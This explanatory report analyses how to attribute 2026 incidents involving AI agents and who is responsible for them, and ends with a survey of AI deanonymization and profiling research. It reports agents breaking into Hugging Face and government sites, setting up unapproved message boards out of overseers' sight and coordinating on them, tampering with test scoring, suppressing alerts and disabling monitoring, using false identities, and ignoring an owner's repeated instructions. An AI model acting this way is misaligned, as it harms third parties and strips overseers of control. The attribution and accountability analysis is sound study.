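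The Polish site also held nearly 120 messages about collecting cancer statistics from the state of Iowa. Agents handed work to one another using wording that also appears in thousands of edits on DseWiki. Most of these messages date from 16 June, when activity on DseWiki jumped.

A shared link to a well-known government page would be weak evidence that two sites are connected, because unrelated agents could find it while researching the same question. A shared set of obscure file numbers is better evidence, and shared wording on the same day is better still. But this evidence only connects the sites to one another. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible for the activity on DseWiki, and that confirmation doesn't extend to a site whose connection to DseWiki is doubtful.

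News reports treated this uncertainty differently. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described a group of volunteers called Swarmchasers, who said they had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites. Most of the finds were only a handful of posts, outsiders had not confirmed many of them, and the volunteers had not linked most of the new sites to any company. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. A handful of posts may contain nothing distinctive to match, so the evidence often supports no more than "likely AI agents, operator unknown".

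The owner of a website can do somewhat better, because it has the full server logs. On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced the results of its own search. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the foundation found unapproved edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and heavy automated traffic, all from agents it "believes" OpenAI operated. The foundation was right to hedge, because server logs can show the address a request came from and the time it arrived, but not the instructions behind it. The foundation also published a list of the edits, so others can check that part of its claim.

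The foundation looked mainly for agents operated by OpenAI, so other companies' agents could have been present even though its announcement reported none. It also said only that the traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. Identifying who sent the traffic would not show that the traffic caused the outage.

Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, made more serious allegations. According to Reuters, it reported that agents "appearing to originate from OpenAI" had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education civil rights website. It also reported that OpenAI's agents had bypassed controls meant to keep bots out of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and linked those agents to two other cases.

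OpenAI replied that "much of the activity" in Transluce's report overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. This is partial support at best, because "much" isn't all and a case under review may turn out to be something else. The company confirmed that its models had accessed information on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access. That statement concerns other agencies, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the claim about the Department of Education. For now, it is reasonable to say that Transluce attributes the attempted hack to OpenAI's agents and that OpenAI has not disputed this in the reply Reuters quotes.

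OpenAI itself may not know in every case whether machines or people acted. One person briefed on its review told Reuters that by mid-September the company had found roughly two dozen incidents of undesirable behaviour, and that the number was still rising as employees went through the logs. The company expected the review to take months.

In another Australian case, the first evidence came from the developer's records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI's agents had broken into a government health data portal in June. OpenAI discovered this in August and told the government on 10 September, by email to a general inbox. An organisation may therefore have had an agent in its systems without noticing anything unusual.

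### Identifying the Hugging Face attacker

Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had broken in, but not whose they were. Evidence from a victim's own servers often has this limit, because the servers record commands, accounts and times, and different models can send identical commands.

OpenAI held the agents' transcripts but did not connect them with the break-in until after Hugging Face had made it public. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, which Willison gives as the date it discovered the attack. Reuters reports that the company announced the connection on 21 July.

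| Date | What was known, and to whom |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI's systems record what they do |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an AI agent system of unknown origin |
| 19 July | An alert reaches OpenAI's staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack with its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the connection |

The best way to test such a connection is to compare the two sets of records. If a transcript contains a command, and the victim's servers received the same command through the same account at the same second, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A few dozen such matches would be close to conclusive, because a forger would need access to both companies' systems.

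Wijk and colleagues confirmed that the agents had written the messages on their board by matching the messages to transcripts. That check could not independently confirm what happened on Hugging Face's servers, because all the data came from OpenAI.

The attribution is still firmer than in the dispute over GTG-1002, where the public had to rely on the developer's account of how much the agents did. Here, the victim, the developer and outside investigators could each have contradicted the others. The victim reported the break-in first, both companies then named OpenAI's models as the source, and the investigators read the transcripts.

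The case also shows why any account needs to give separate dates for when people learned that an AI was responsible and when they learned which company's AI it was. A newspaper that blamed OpenAI on 17 July would have guessed correctly.

### People behind the agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network, similar to Reddit, that presented itself in early 2026 as a place where only AI agents could post. Some of the agents' conversations were startling. *Best Of Moltbook*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes one in which an agent founded "The Claw Republic" and wrote a manifesto for it. Many readers took such posts as evidence of what AI systems do when left alone.

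*AI or human?* (Desmarais, 2026) reported on a study suggesting that people might be behind some of the site's posts. The security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected and counted about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, or one person for every 88 agents. The news site 404 Media reported that the same exposure let people post as any agent. The Network Contagion Research Institute examined about 47,000 posts from the first three days and called the division between human and AI authorship "fundamentally ambiguous".

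Given these findings, a Moltbook account's claim to be an AI was almost no evidence that an AI wrote its posts. Every account made that claim, so its likelihood ratio was about 1. But the findings don't show that people wrote most of the posts. Someone who owns 88 agents may not direct what any of them write, and a weakness that lets people impersonate agents doesn't show how many people used it.

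*Best Of Moltbook* argues that people could not have written all the comments on Moltbook, because too many appeared too quickly. Its author also asked his own agent to take part, and it wrote similar comments. This shows that agents were able to write such posts, so a human author isn't needed to explain them. But he adds that any particularly interesting post might still have originated with a person.

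An estimate of how much of a site is automated can't be applied to a post that somebody picked out because it was remarkable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people write 20 of every 1,000 posts and agents write the rest. If half of the people's posts are striking, compared with 1 per cent of the agents', each group produces about 10 striking posts. Because people share the interesting posts, anyone who reads only the famous ones would be reading human work about half the time, even though agents write 98 per cent of all posts.

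Labelling a Moltbook post "human" or "machine" hides how much a person controlled it. A person can type a post, tell an agent exactly what to post, give it a character to play, or start it and leave it running. Software sends the post in every case except the first. *When Agents Talk* (2026), which analyses 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts over seventeen days, describes the site's agents as typically configured and overseen by people.

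Some of the worst behaviour on the site came from such instructions. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, identified accounts named "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan" as the most prolific manipulators. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, the researcher Riegler says the agents "were instructed to have this behaviour" and did not come up with it on their own.

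RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026) describes how a person programs an agent, the agent posts something, and readers take the post for the agent's own idea. Esteban Ponce de León of DFRLab, which studies online manipulation, calls this a break in the "attribution chain". Someone who wants to spread a message without answering for it could do this deliberately. An investigator who stops after proving that software wrote the post would then reach the conclusion that person wanted.

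Posting times offer a test that doesn't depend on what an account says. Software that wakes an agent on a schedule tends to produce posts at regular intervals, while people post in bursts between meals, work and sleep. A simple measure of how much the intervals vary is the coefficient of variation, σ/μ, where μ is the average interval between an account's posts and σ is the standard deviation of those intervals. An account with intervals of 29, 30 and 31 minutes scores about 0.03, while one with intervals of 2, 5 and 300 minutes scores about 1.4. An investigator would want dozens of intervals from each account, since a few can look regular or irregular by chance.

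A test for regularity can fail in both directions, because a person can post on a regular schedule using ordinary software, and an agent that responds to events can appear as irregular as a person. The agents on DseWiki are now among the best-attested AI authors, but they would probably have failed such a test because they worked in rounds with long breaks and very short deadlines.

Even a correct result shows only what triggered the post. A low score is evidence that a schedule triggered the agent, and a sudden irregular post from a normally regular account is reason to suspect that its owner stepped in. But an owner can write instructions once and never touch the account again. An agent told to behave like Hitler could post exactly every 30 minutes for a month, even though a person chose that behaviour.

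## Deciding whether the agents coordinated and who is responsible

Even if several AI agents took part in an act, they may not have coordinated. Copies of one model have had the same training, so they often have the same ideas when they face the same task. By 17:00 UTC on 8 July 2026, some of the agents that OpenAI was testing had begun leaving messages for one another on a board. About six hours later, an agent called PHASEONE10841 set up another board, which agents later used in the attack on Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, PHASEONE10841 did not know about the earlier board. Agents had apparently invented much the same unapproved channel twice in one day, independently.

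### Sixty agents and one target

Suppose 100 agents each choose an organisation to attack, and each has a 0.05 probability of choosing a particular hospital. If they choose independently, the expected number that choose the hospital is 100 × 0.05 = 5. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number usually is from 5, is √(100 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.2.

An investigator finds that 60 of the 100 agents picked the hospital. If each had picked it independently with a probability of 5 per cent, the expected number would be 5. Sixty is about 25 standard deviations above that, and the chance of a result at least that high is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰. At least one of the assumptions is therefore wrong, but it may be the 5 per cent rate rather than independence. If all 100 agents had found the same web page describing the hospital's defences as weak, the page might have raised each agent's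 probability of picking it to 60 per cent. The expected number would then be 60, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, even if the agents had never communicated.

A shared cause can also make unconnected agents look connected. Suppose the web page is online on half of all days, and each agent picks the hospital with probability 0.6 on those days and 0.05 on the others. Averaged over all days, each agent picks the hospital 32.5 per cent of the time. If their choices were independent across all days, two agents would both pick it about 10.6 per cent of the time. They both pick it about 18.1 per cent of the time because the page makes both more likely to do so on the same days. The apparent connection disappears when only the days with the page online are counted, since both agents then pick the hospital 36 per cent of the time, which is 0.6 × 0.6.

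In symbols, agents *A* and *B* that have only a shared cause *Z* in common satisfy

P(*A* and *B* | *Z*) = P(*A* | *Z*) × P(*B* | *Z*)

where the vertical line means "given". An investigator looking for coordination has to hold the shared causes fixed and see whether one agent's behaviour still depends on another's. Suppose all 100 agents saw the web page, but only 50 also read another agent's message recommending the hospital. The page alone predicts about 30 choices in each half. If 48 readers and 12 non-readers chose the hospital, the gap is 72 percentage points, whereas chance would produce a gap of more than about 19 points only one time in twenty. The message is then the likely explanation, provided that the readers and non-readers were alike beforehand.

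### Evidence that a shared cause cannot easily explain

Outside a laboratory, an investigator has to rely on what the agents did, because nobody has divided them into readers and non-readers. Some kinds of behaviour are much harder than others to explain without coordination.

If an agent changes course after a message is posted, that is good evidence of coordination provided the agent had read the message and changed course because of its contents. On the morning of 11 July, the agent MARB051 was working on a way to interfere with the scoring of its test when another agent posted a working method for extracting data from Hugging Face. MARB051 reasoned that this mattered more than its own project, switched to it, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. Timing alone would prove little here. Agents sent an average of nearly ten messages and files a minute, so almost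 anything an agent did came shortly after some message.

Division of labour is better evidence of coordination than similarity is, because copies of one model tend to duplicate one another's work. If ten agents each choose one of ten jobs at random, they will cover between six and seven of the jobs on average, and all ten about once in 2,800 tries. Covering all ten is even less likely if a shared cause draws the agents to the same job.

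In July, the agent that had taken over PHASEONE10841's work told another agent which parts of a system it would examine and suggested parts for the other, so that they would not duplicate effort. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents specialised in what they called "lanes". Agents may also divide work because their operator assigned them different jobs in advance. OpenAI had given its agents many different test tasks, but it had not assigned any agent to Hugging Face, so its assignments cannot explain why agents took different parts of that attack.

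An agent's use of another agent's result is convincing evidence of coordination when the result is too specific for both to have produced independently. Two agents may both think of looking for passwords, but they will not independently make up the same one. The same reasoning applies to data about what has just happened in another agent's run, which an agent could not have learned from shared training. When one agent reported that its working environment had crashed and restarted, others suggested that a memory shortage was the cause. They dropped the theory after more agents reported restarts without any shortage, and one agent later built an automatic log so that the group could study the pattern.

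Sacrifices that help only others are also hard to explain by a shared wish to pass a test, but the investigator has to ask what the agent thought it was giving up. An agent called EARLY[big] still had a very large budget when others asked it to end its run for the sake of an experiment. It hesitated because it would lose its own chance. The others urged it on, and it agreed, reasoning that its chance might already be close to nothing. It therefore thought it was giving up less than its unused budget suggests. The agents' exchange is better evidence of coordination than the sacrifice itself, since a model trained to be helpful might leave useful notes for anyone without responding to another agent.

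Agents can be wrong about their own influence. PHASEONE10841 apparently believed that the other agents on its board had discovered messaging at the same time it did, but its own message had prompted many of them. The investigators also warn that the model they used for analysis may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

### What the Hugging Face samples establish

About 20 per cent of the agents active on the board were taking part in the attack when an agent confirmed the first successful method of extracting data. As the attack grew, participation quickly rose to over 90 per cent of the 533 active agents. The size and timing of this rise are strong evidence that the news on the board changed what agents did.

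The board may not account for the whole 90 per cent. Nearly all the agents ran on the same model and many had impossible tasks, so the same news would have tempted them in the same way. Agents that had found and read an unapproved board may also have been more willing to cheat than agents that had not.

The investigators analysed only agents that had used the board and did not compare them with agents that never found it, so the published figures cannot show how much reading the board raised an agent's probability of attacking. Running the same tasks with and without a shared channel would show this, but OpenAI may struggle to do so with the original model, which it said was not available even to its own researchers.

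The messages best explain how so many agents were able to attack, because they carried one agent's discovery to hundreds of others. Shared training and impossible tasks help to explain why so many were inclined to. The attack was coordinated, but it would be wrong to say that 90 per cent of the agents were following orders. The investigators labelled the reasons of 100 agents that joined, and only 25 of those agents cited an assignment or a division of labour.

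The other much-quoted figure comes from the random sample of 30 agents, nine of which had received work traceable to PHASEONE10841's successor. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 48 per cent, or about 200 to 570 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board. Even 200 agents is a lot for one orchestrator to reach. But an agent that received an assignment may not have carried it out, and one that did might have done the same work anyway. This orchestrator did not lead the attack on Hugging Face, so the sample is evidence of delegation on the board in general.

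### Causing, directing, permitting and failing to prevent

Agents cannot pay a fine or obey a court order, so a finding that they coordinated does not settle which people or companies should be held responsible for the result. A company *causes* an agent's act if the act would not have happened without something the company did. It *directs* the act if it asks the agent to do it. It *permits* the act if it knows about the act, has the authority to refuse and lets it go ahead. It *fails to prevent* the act if it could have stopped the act, had reason to expect it and had a duty to do something about it.

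The table applies these distinctions to the operator, the developer and the host, meaning whoever provides the computers or website that an agent uses.

| | Operator | Developer | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | Starts the agent and sets its task | Trains the model | Provides the computers or website |
| Directing | Asks for the harmful act | Trains or instructs the model to do it | Asks for it, which would be unusual |
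| Permitting | Sees the act under way and lets it continue | Knows of the misuse and keeps serving the user | Learns of the abuse and leaves access open |
| Failing to prevent | Gives needless access or does not watch | Leaves out safeguards or ignores warnings | Neglects a weakness it should have fixed |

Causation is the easiest link to prove but the least useful for deciding who is responsible, because the operator, the developer and the host have usually all helped cause the attack. OpenAI was both operator and developer in the July attack, and the record contains no instruction from it to break into Hugging Face. Its staff came close to permitting an improvised message board when they let an earlier test continue after an alert about it. They could not have permitted the attack on Hugging Face in the same sense, because they did not know about it. The agents also worked partly from a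 customer's computing environment on Modal, a cloud service, and Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July to have them locked out. A host's responsibility in such a case depends largely on how it acts once it knows about the attack.

In a later case, one company ran the agents and another had developed their model. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that in October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI, gave an impossible task to agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The company wanted to see whether they would behave like OpenAI's agents even with safeguards on. It often told them never to stop or give up, and some had internet access. The agents tried to hack the website of Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, and used false identities to ask its employees for test answers. Both organisations said the agents had not reached private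 data.

On this account, Trajectory Labs did not direct the hacking, but it has little excuse for failing to prevent it. It designed the test around the possibility that agents would misbehave, and it controlled their instructions and internet access. Google's responsibility is harder to judge. Its safeguards did not stop the attempts, but it may not have known in advance how this customer would use the model.

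Responsibility can shift towards the developer when the operator has tried to stop the agent. NewCore, a company that sells security for AI agents, found that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had tried 31 times in five days to get into apps on employees' accounts. All the attempts failed. One owner had told the bot four times not to act on its own. xAI confirmed that the bot had no switch to turn this behaviour off, and added one after NewCore reported the problem. Until then, only xAI could have reliably prevented the attempts, unless the owner gave up the bot.

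### California's complaint against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, this is the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. The People of the State of California are the only plaintiff in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, although the Daily Caller News Foundation suggests a joint case by describing California as one of a dozen states suing over the company's alleged lack of safety measures. Eight other states had sued OpenAI a month earlier, but over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users.

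The defendants are OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties the state has not yet named. California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards, removed protections during training and testing, and told the public that it strictly controlled its tests. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies and of answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has not yet proved them.

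The state's argument does not depend on OpenAI having directed the attack, although the complaint opens by referring to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* sets out two claims. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. On this second claim, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

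The allegation that OpenAI misled the public depends mainly on what the company promised and what it did, and very little on how the agents reasoned or how far they coordinated. The nuisance claim depends more on the danger the testing created and whether OpenAI should have foreseen it.

OpenAI has described the attack as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Both descriptions can be true, because an act that nobody directed can still be predictable.

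There is good evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen some kind of trouble. Its agents had been using unapproved message boards since May, and outside researchers think some employees visited the German wiki in June. It is less clear that the company could have foreseen hundreds of agents breaking into another company, because nobody had documented such a break-in before. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. That wording leaves room for doubt about whether OpenAI acted knowingly, since missing the signs would suggest carelessness instead.

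Some of the state's evidence dates from after July and bears more on whether a court should order changes now than on OpenAI's conduct then. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports two of Bonta's points: that OpenAI reported in October that internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and that a month later it published research finding more capable models harder to supervise. OpenAI could not have relied on either finding in July.

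The complaint cites OpenAI's reported admission that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks, although Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" could suggest otherwise. The total is still important because, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), it is higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

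California wants a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000, and the order would matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties. A different way of counting could produce a far larger sum.

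OpenAI first responded through its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, who told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He added that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. These steps are relevant to whether a court order against OpenAI is still needed, but not to whether its earlier promises were misleading. His point about other labs could help California, because a danger that every major lab has identified is easier to foresee, at least from the time they identified it. No court had ruled on California's claims when the state filed them.

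Other companies face a similar case. Four days before California sued, four organisations, including Public Citizen, filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It relies on the same unfair competition law. Its examples include a false report to the Philadelphia police, which the plaintiffs trace to an Anthropic model. The plaintiffs also refer to reports that the companies were investigating "thousands" of autonomous attacks and similar losses of control, but these reports do not establish that thousands of attacks took place.

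### When there may be nobody to hold responsible

Years before these lawsuits, Schnader (2019), in *Mal-Who?*, considered a harder case, in which an AI system exists only online, runs across many computers and acts without direction from its creator. He distinguished technical attribution, which identifies an attacker or an intermediary, from legal attribution, which assigns responsibility to a state or another actor. Legal attribution needs some technical evidence linking the attack to someone, and that evidence may be missing if the system has no evident owner and nobody can explain why it acted. The system's location is also uncertain, because it could count as being where most of its servers are or where its data is.

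Schnader proposed four remedies: a register of AI systems, a standard for how explainable they must be, human control of any legal entity created for an AI, and a right for every state to act against malicious systems that hide their links to people. He acknowledged that machine learning in 2019 was far from producing such a system.

The agents of July 2026 came closer to Schnader's scenario in what they could do, but they did not create the legal gap he described. They had an operator all along, even while the victim did not know who it was, and they depended on runs that could be ended. Schnader's argument applies better to an open-weight model released anonymously that keeps running on stolen computers. Even then, a person would have released it, though investigators might never learn who.

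Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, rejects the excuse that an agent "went rogue". He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that companies should be responsible for the autonomous AI they deploy, just as a dog's owner is responsible when it bites someone. On this view, it does not matter that OpenAI never directed the attack. The rule would also give companies a reason to find out what their agents are doing, since they could no longer use ignorance as a defence.

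The comparison with a dog and its owner is less helpful when more than one party could be the owner. In the Epoch AI case, Google trained the model and Trajectory Labs ran it with instructions never to give up. Schneier's emphasis on deployment suggests that Trajectory Labs is responsible, but Google also deployed the model by selling access to it. Developers would have little reason to improve their safeguards if the operator were always blamed. Always blaming the developer would excuse customers who ignored obvious risks.

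Responsibility is harder to assign when the coordinating agents belong to different operators. Suppose that five companies each run 20 agents, that all 100 join an attack, and that any 60 would have been enough for it to succeed. If one company's agents had not taken part, the other 80 would still have succeeded. Each company can therefore correctly say that the attack would have happened without its agents, even though the five companies' agents together carried out all of it. Whether a company contributed significantly and whether it could have stopped its own agents are more sensible tests of its responsibility than whether the attack needed those agents.

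A memo from a workshop that the Cooperative AI Foundation held with the Brookings Institution in Paris deals with such groups. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* groups its proposals into five areas:

- standard identifiers for agents and registers of models, so that investigators can trace an act to someone;
- tests of how agents behave with other agents, including whether they collude;
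- continuous monitoring, with automatic containment that works at the agents' speed;
- ways of reporting incidents before they spread;
- liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards that reward responsible behaviour.

The identifiers revive part of Schnader's idea of a register. They would have helped in July, because Hugging Face could have asked OpenAI to stop its agents as soon as it saw them. But an identifier works only if the agent cannot remove or copy it, and criminals running open-weight models have no reason to attach one. Identifiers would therefore be most useful for tracing the agents of companies that follow the rules, including the agents in the largest self-organised attack so far.

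Automatic containment, which would cut the agents off from one another until someone had investigated, would not have depended on OpenAI's staff understanding the June alert. But it would interrupt harmless work whenever it raised a false alarm, so its designers would need a reliable way to tell permitted coordination from collusion.

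## Judging what an AI system can work out about a person

The second risk is that AI systems study people without permission. A claim like "AI profiled thousands of users" could mean that software saved their forum posts, worked out their incomes, or guessed how each would answer a question nobody had asked. Researchers have tested most of these abilities separately, and a high score on one is often weak evidence about the others.

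### The stages of human modelling

Human modelling can involve up to six stages, and each has its own test of accuracy.

| Stage | What it adds | How to measure its accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting text and records | Raw material | Share of the person's existing records that the system found |
| Linking them to one person | A name, or a connection between accounts | Precision (share of proposed matches that are right) and recall (share of possible matches found) |
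| Inferring traits | Facts the person may never have stated, such as age or income | Agreement with a known answer, preferably the person's own |
| Predicting choices | What the person will do in a given situation | Probability the model gave to the choice the person then made |
| Simulating responses | Answers to questions nobody has put to the person | Agreement with the person's real answers, compared with how often the person repeats them |
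| Persuading | A change in what the person thinks or does | Difference from people whom researchers randomly assigned to a neutral conversation |

A system can skip stages or take them in another order. When one stage depends on another, errors in the earlier stage carry into the later one. If a system links 90 per cent of accounts to the right person and then infers a trait correctly for 80 per cent of those correctly linked accounts, both steps are right for only 72 per cent of all accounts. A wrong link is especially misleading because the resulting profile may accurately describe somebody else.

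### Putting a name to an account

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether AI agents could identify people from their posts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They chose 338 users who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so that the agents' answers could be checked, then removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent with web access named 226 of them correctly, a recall of 67 per cent. It named the wrong person 25 times, so its precision was 90 per cent. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, and the same work could take a human investigator hours.

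People who publish their names next to their posts have probably been less careful than people who want to stay anonymous, so the researchers accept that the recall they measured may be higher than it would be for other users. They are more confident about precision, because they see no reason a careful attacker would guess wrongly more often about those users.

They also tried the agent on interviews that had been partly redacted to protect people's privacy. Anthropic had published the interviews, in which 125 scientists discussed their use of AI, and the researchers picked 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agent proposed 11 names, and the researchers judged nine to be right. They judged the names by hand and say that nobody can fully verify the accuracy.

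How much a person has written makes a large difference to whether a system can identify them. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's comments about films into two profiles and had a system match them. At 90 per cent precision, it matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more. The warning that "AI can identify anonymous users" is therefore fair for people who have written a lot, but close to false for some others.

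Precision also depends on whether there is anyone to find. Every Hacker News user in the test had a public page that matched, but the owner of an ordinary account may not. Lermen and colleagues express this as

precision = π × TPR ÷ [π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR]

where π is the share of accounts whose owners can be found. TPR is the share of those owners that the system names correctly, and FMR is the share that it names wrongly. FPIR is the share of accounts with no findable owner for which the system names someone anyway.

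In the Hacker News test, every account had a findable owner (π = 1), and the agent named the right person for 67 per cent of them (TPR = 0.67) and the wrong person for 7 per cent (FMR = 0.07). If only one account in ten had a findable owner, and the agent named someone for 5 per cent of the rest (an invented figure), precision would be 0.067 ÷ (0.067 + 0.007 + 0.045), or about 56 per cent. Nearly half the names it gave would be wrong, even with the same TPR and FMR.

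A system can keep its precision high by answering only when it has very strong evidence. Lermen and colleagues estimate that one of their systems would still find 9 per cent of findable Reddit users at 90 per cent precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is much less certain than it looks, because the test included only about 5,000 accounts with no match. A single false match among them would have lowered the estimated precision to about 4 per cent, so there must have been none. But a system that makes no mistakes in 5,000 tries could still have a true error rate of 6 in 10,000, in which case fewer than 2 per cent of its matches would be right.

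### Inferring traits from posts

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues described someone complaining online about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4, then the leading model, connected the manoeuvre with Melbourne. The researchers gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight traits, including age, location and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5 per cent of the time, and its first three guesses included the right answer 95.2 per cent of the time.

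The models are now old, but the way the study defined a right answer still matters for interpreting figures of this kind. The researchers read the profiles themselves and recorded the traits they could infer, with the help of forum names that they withheld from the models. They did not have the users' own accounts of their traits to check against. The 85.5 per cent is therefore the rate at which GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. If a user had lied about her age and both the researchers and GPT-4 had believed her, the study would have counted GPT-4's answer as correct.

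The readers also left blank most of the 4,160 possible answers (eight traits for each of 520 people). The researchers tested the models on the 1,066 answers of which they were reasonably sure, so the study does not show how well a model would guess the other three-quarters. Accuracy varied by trait, from 97.8 per cent for sex to 62.5 per cent for income, which had only about 40 answers to check.

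The models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took about a 240th of the time. When the researchers ran the comments through a commercial tool that removes places, names, dates and similar details, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 per cent to 55 per cent. The tool worked best where the person had more or less stated the trait, and had much less effect where a reader had to infer it from dialect or context. An operator's statement that it anonymised its data therefore doesn't show that nobody could infer anything personal from it.

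Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that tried to draw out its users' age, sex and location while pretending to make friendly conversation. It got 59.2 per cent of these right across 224 conversations. The simulated users were other copies of GPT-4 instructed to keep the information private, so the result shows that such a chatbot was possible but is not a reliable estimate of how often it would succeed with real people.

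### Why most of the people a system flags may be the wrong ones

Even an accurate system can be wrong about most of the people it flags if the trait it looks for is rare. Suppose a company uses software to scan the posts of 10,000 people for signs of an illness that 1 per cent of them have. The software flags 90 per cent of the people who are ill (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 95 per cent of those who are not (its specificity). It would therefore flag 90 people who are ill and 495 who are not.

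| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 people flagged, about 15 per cent, are ill. There are so many more healthy people than ill people that a small error rate among the healthy produces more flags than a high detection rate among the ill.

The company could still advertise the software as 95 per cent accurate, because it is right about 9,495 of the 10,000 people. But software that flagged nobody would be right about 9,900. If 20 per cent of the people had the illness, the same software would flag 2,200 and be right about 1,800 of them, or 82 per cent. Someone judging such a claim therefore needs to know how common the trait is among the people searched, as well as how accurate the software is.

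A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes. If a second test had the same error rates as the first but unrelated errors, and was run on everyone the first had flagged, it would flag 81 of the sick people and about 25 of the healthy ones. About 77 per cent of the people flagged twice would then be sick. A second model reading the same posts would probably repeat many of the first one's errors, just as a cloud address and a burst of speed can be one clue counted twice.

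A model can also do harm when it is wrong, as it is about the 495 healthy people. An insurer could charge them more or an employer could turn them down, and they could hardly correct a record they didn't know existed. A company accused of profiling people cannot excuse itself by showing that its guesses were poor, because although it may have learned fewer secrets, it also wronged more people who had nothing to hide.

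### Predicting choices

Some models predict what people will do without first inferring any traits. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, using 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They trained it on the choices of 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on those of the rest.

The researchers scored each prediction as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the participant then made, and averaged the scores over all choices. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and right would score 0. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This means Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent on a typical trial, while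 the others gave it 56 or 57 per cent. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, though by a moderate amount.

The tasks were also very different from everyday decisions. Typical experiments had people pick between slot machines or remember items, and the model was given a record of what each participant had done so far. Centaur also did better than unmodified Llama on experiments with a new cover story, an extra option or a new subject, such as logical reasoning. These are good tests of whether it can handle unfamiliar experiments, but they provide no evidence that it could predict how a particular person would vote or what she would buy.

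Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts behaviour remarkably well but raises theoretical concerns about that interpretation. For surveillance, it matters little whether a model works the way a mind does, as long as its predictions are right. The objection becomes important when someone uses the model in circumstances unlike its training, because if the model has only matched patterns in behaviour, there is less reason to expect those patterns to hold.

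### Simulating individuals and simulating groups

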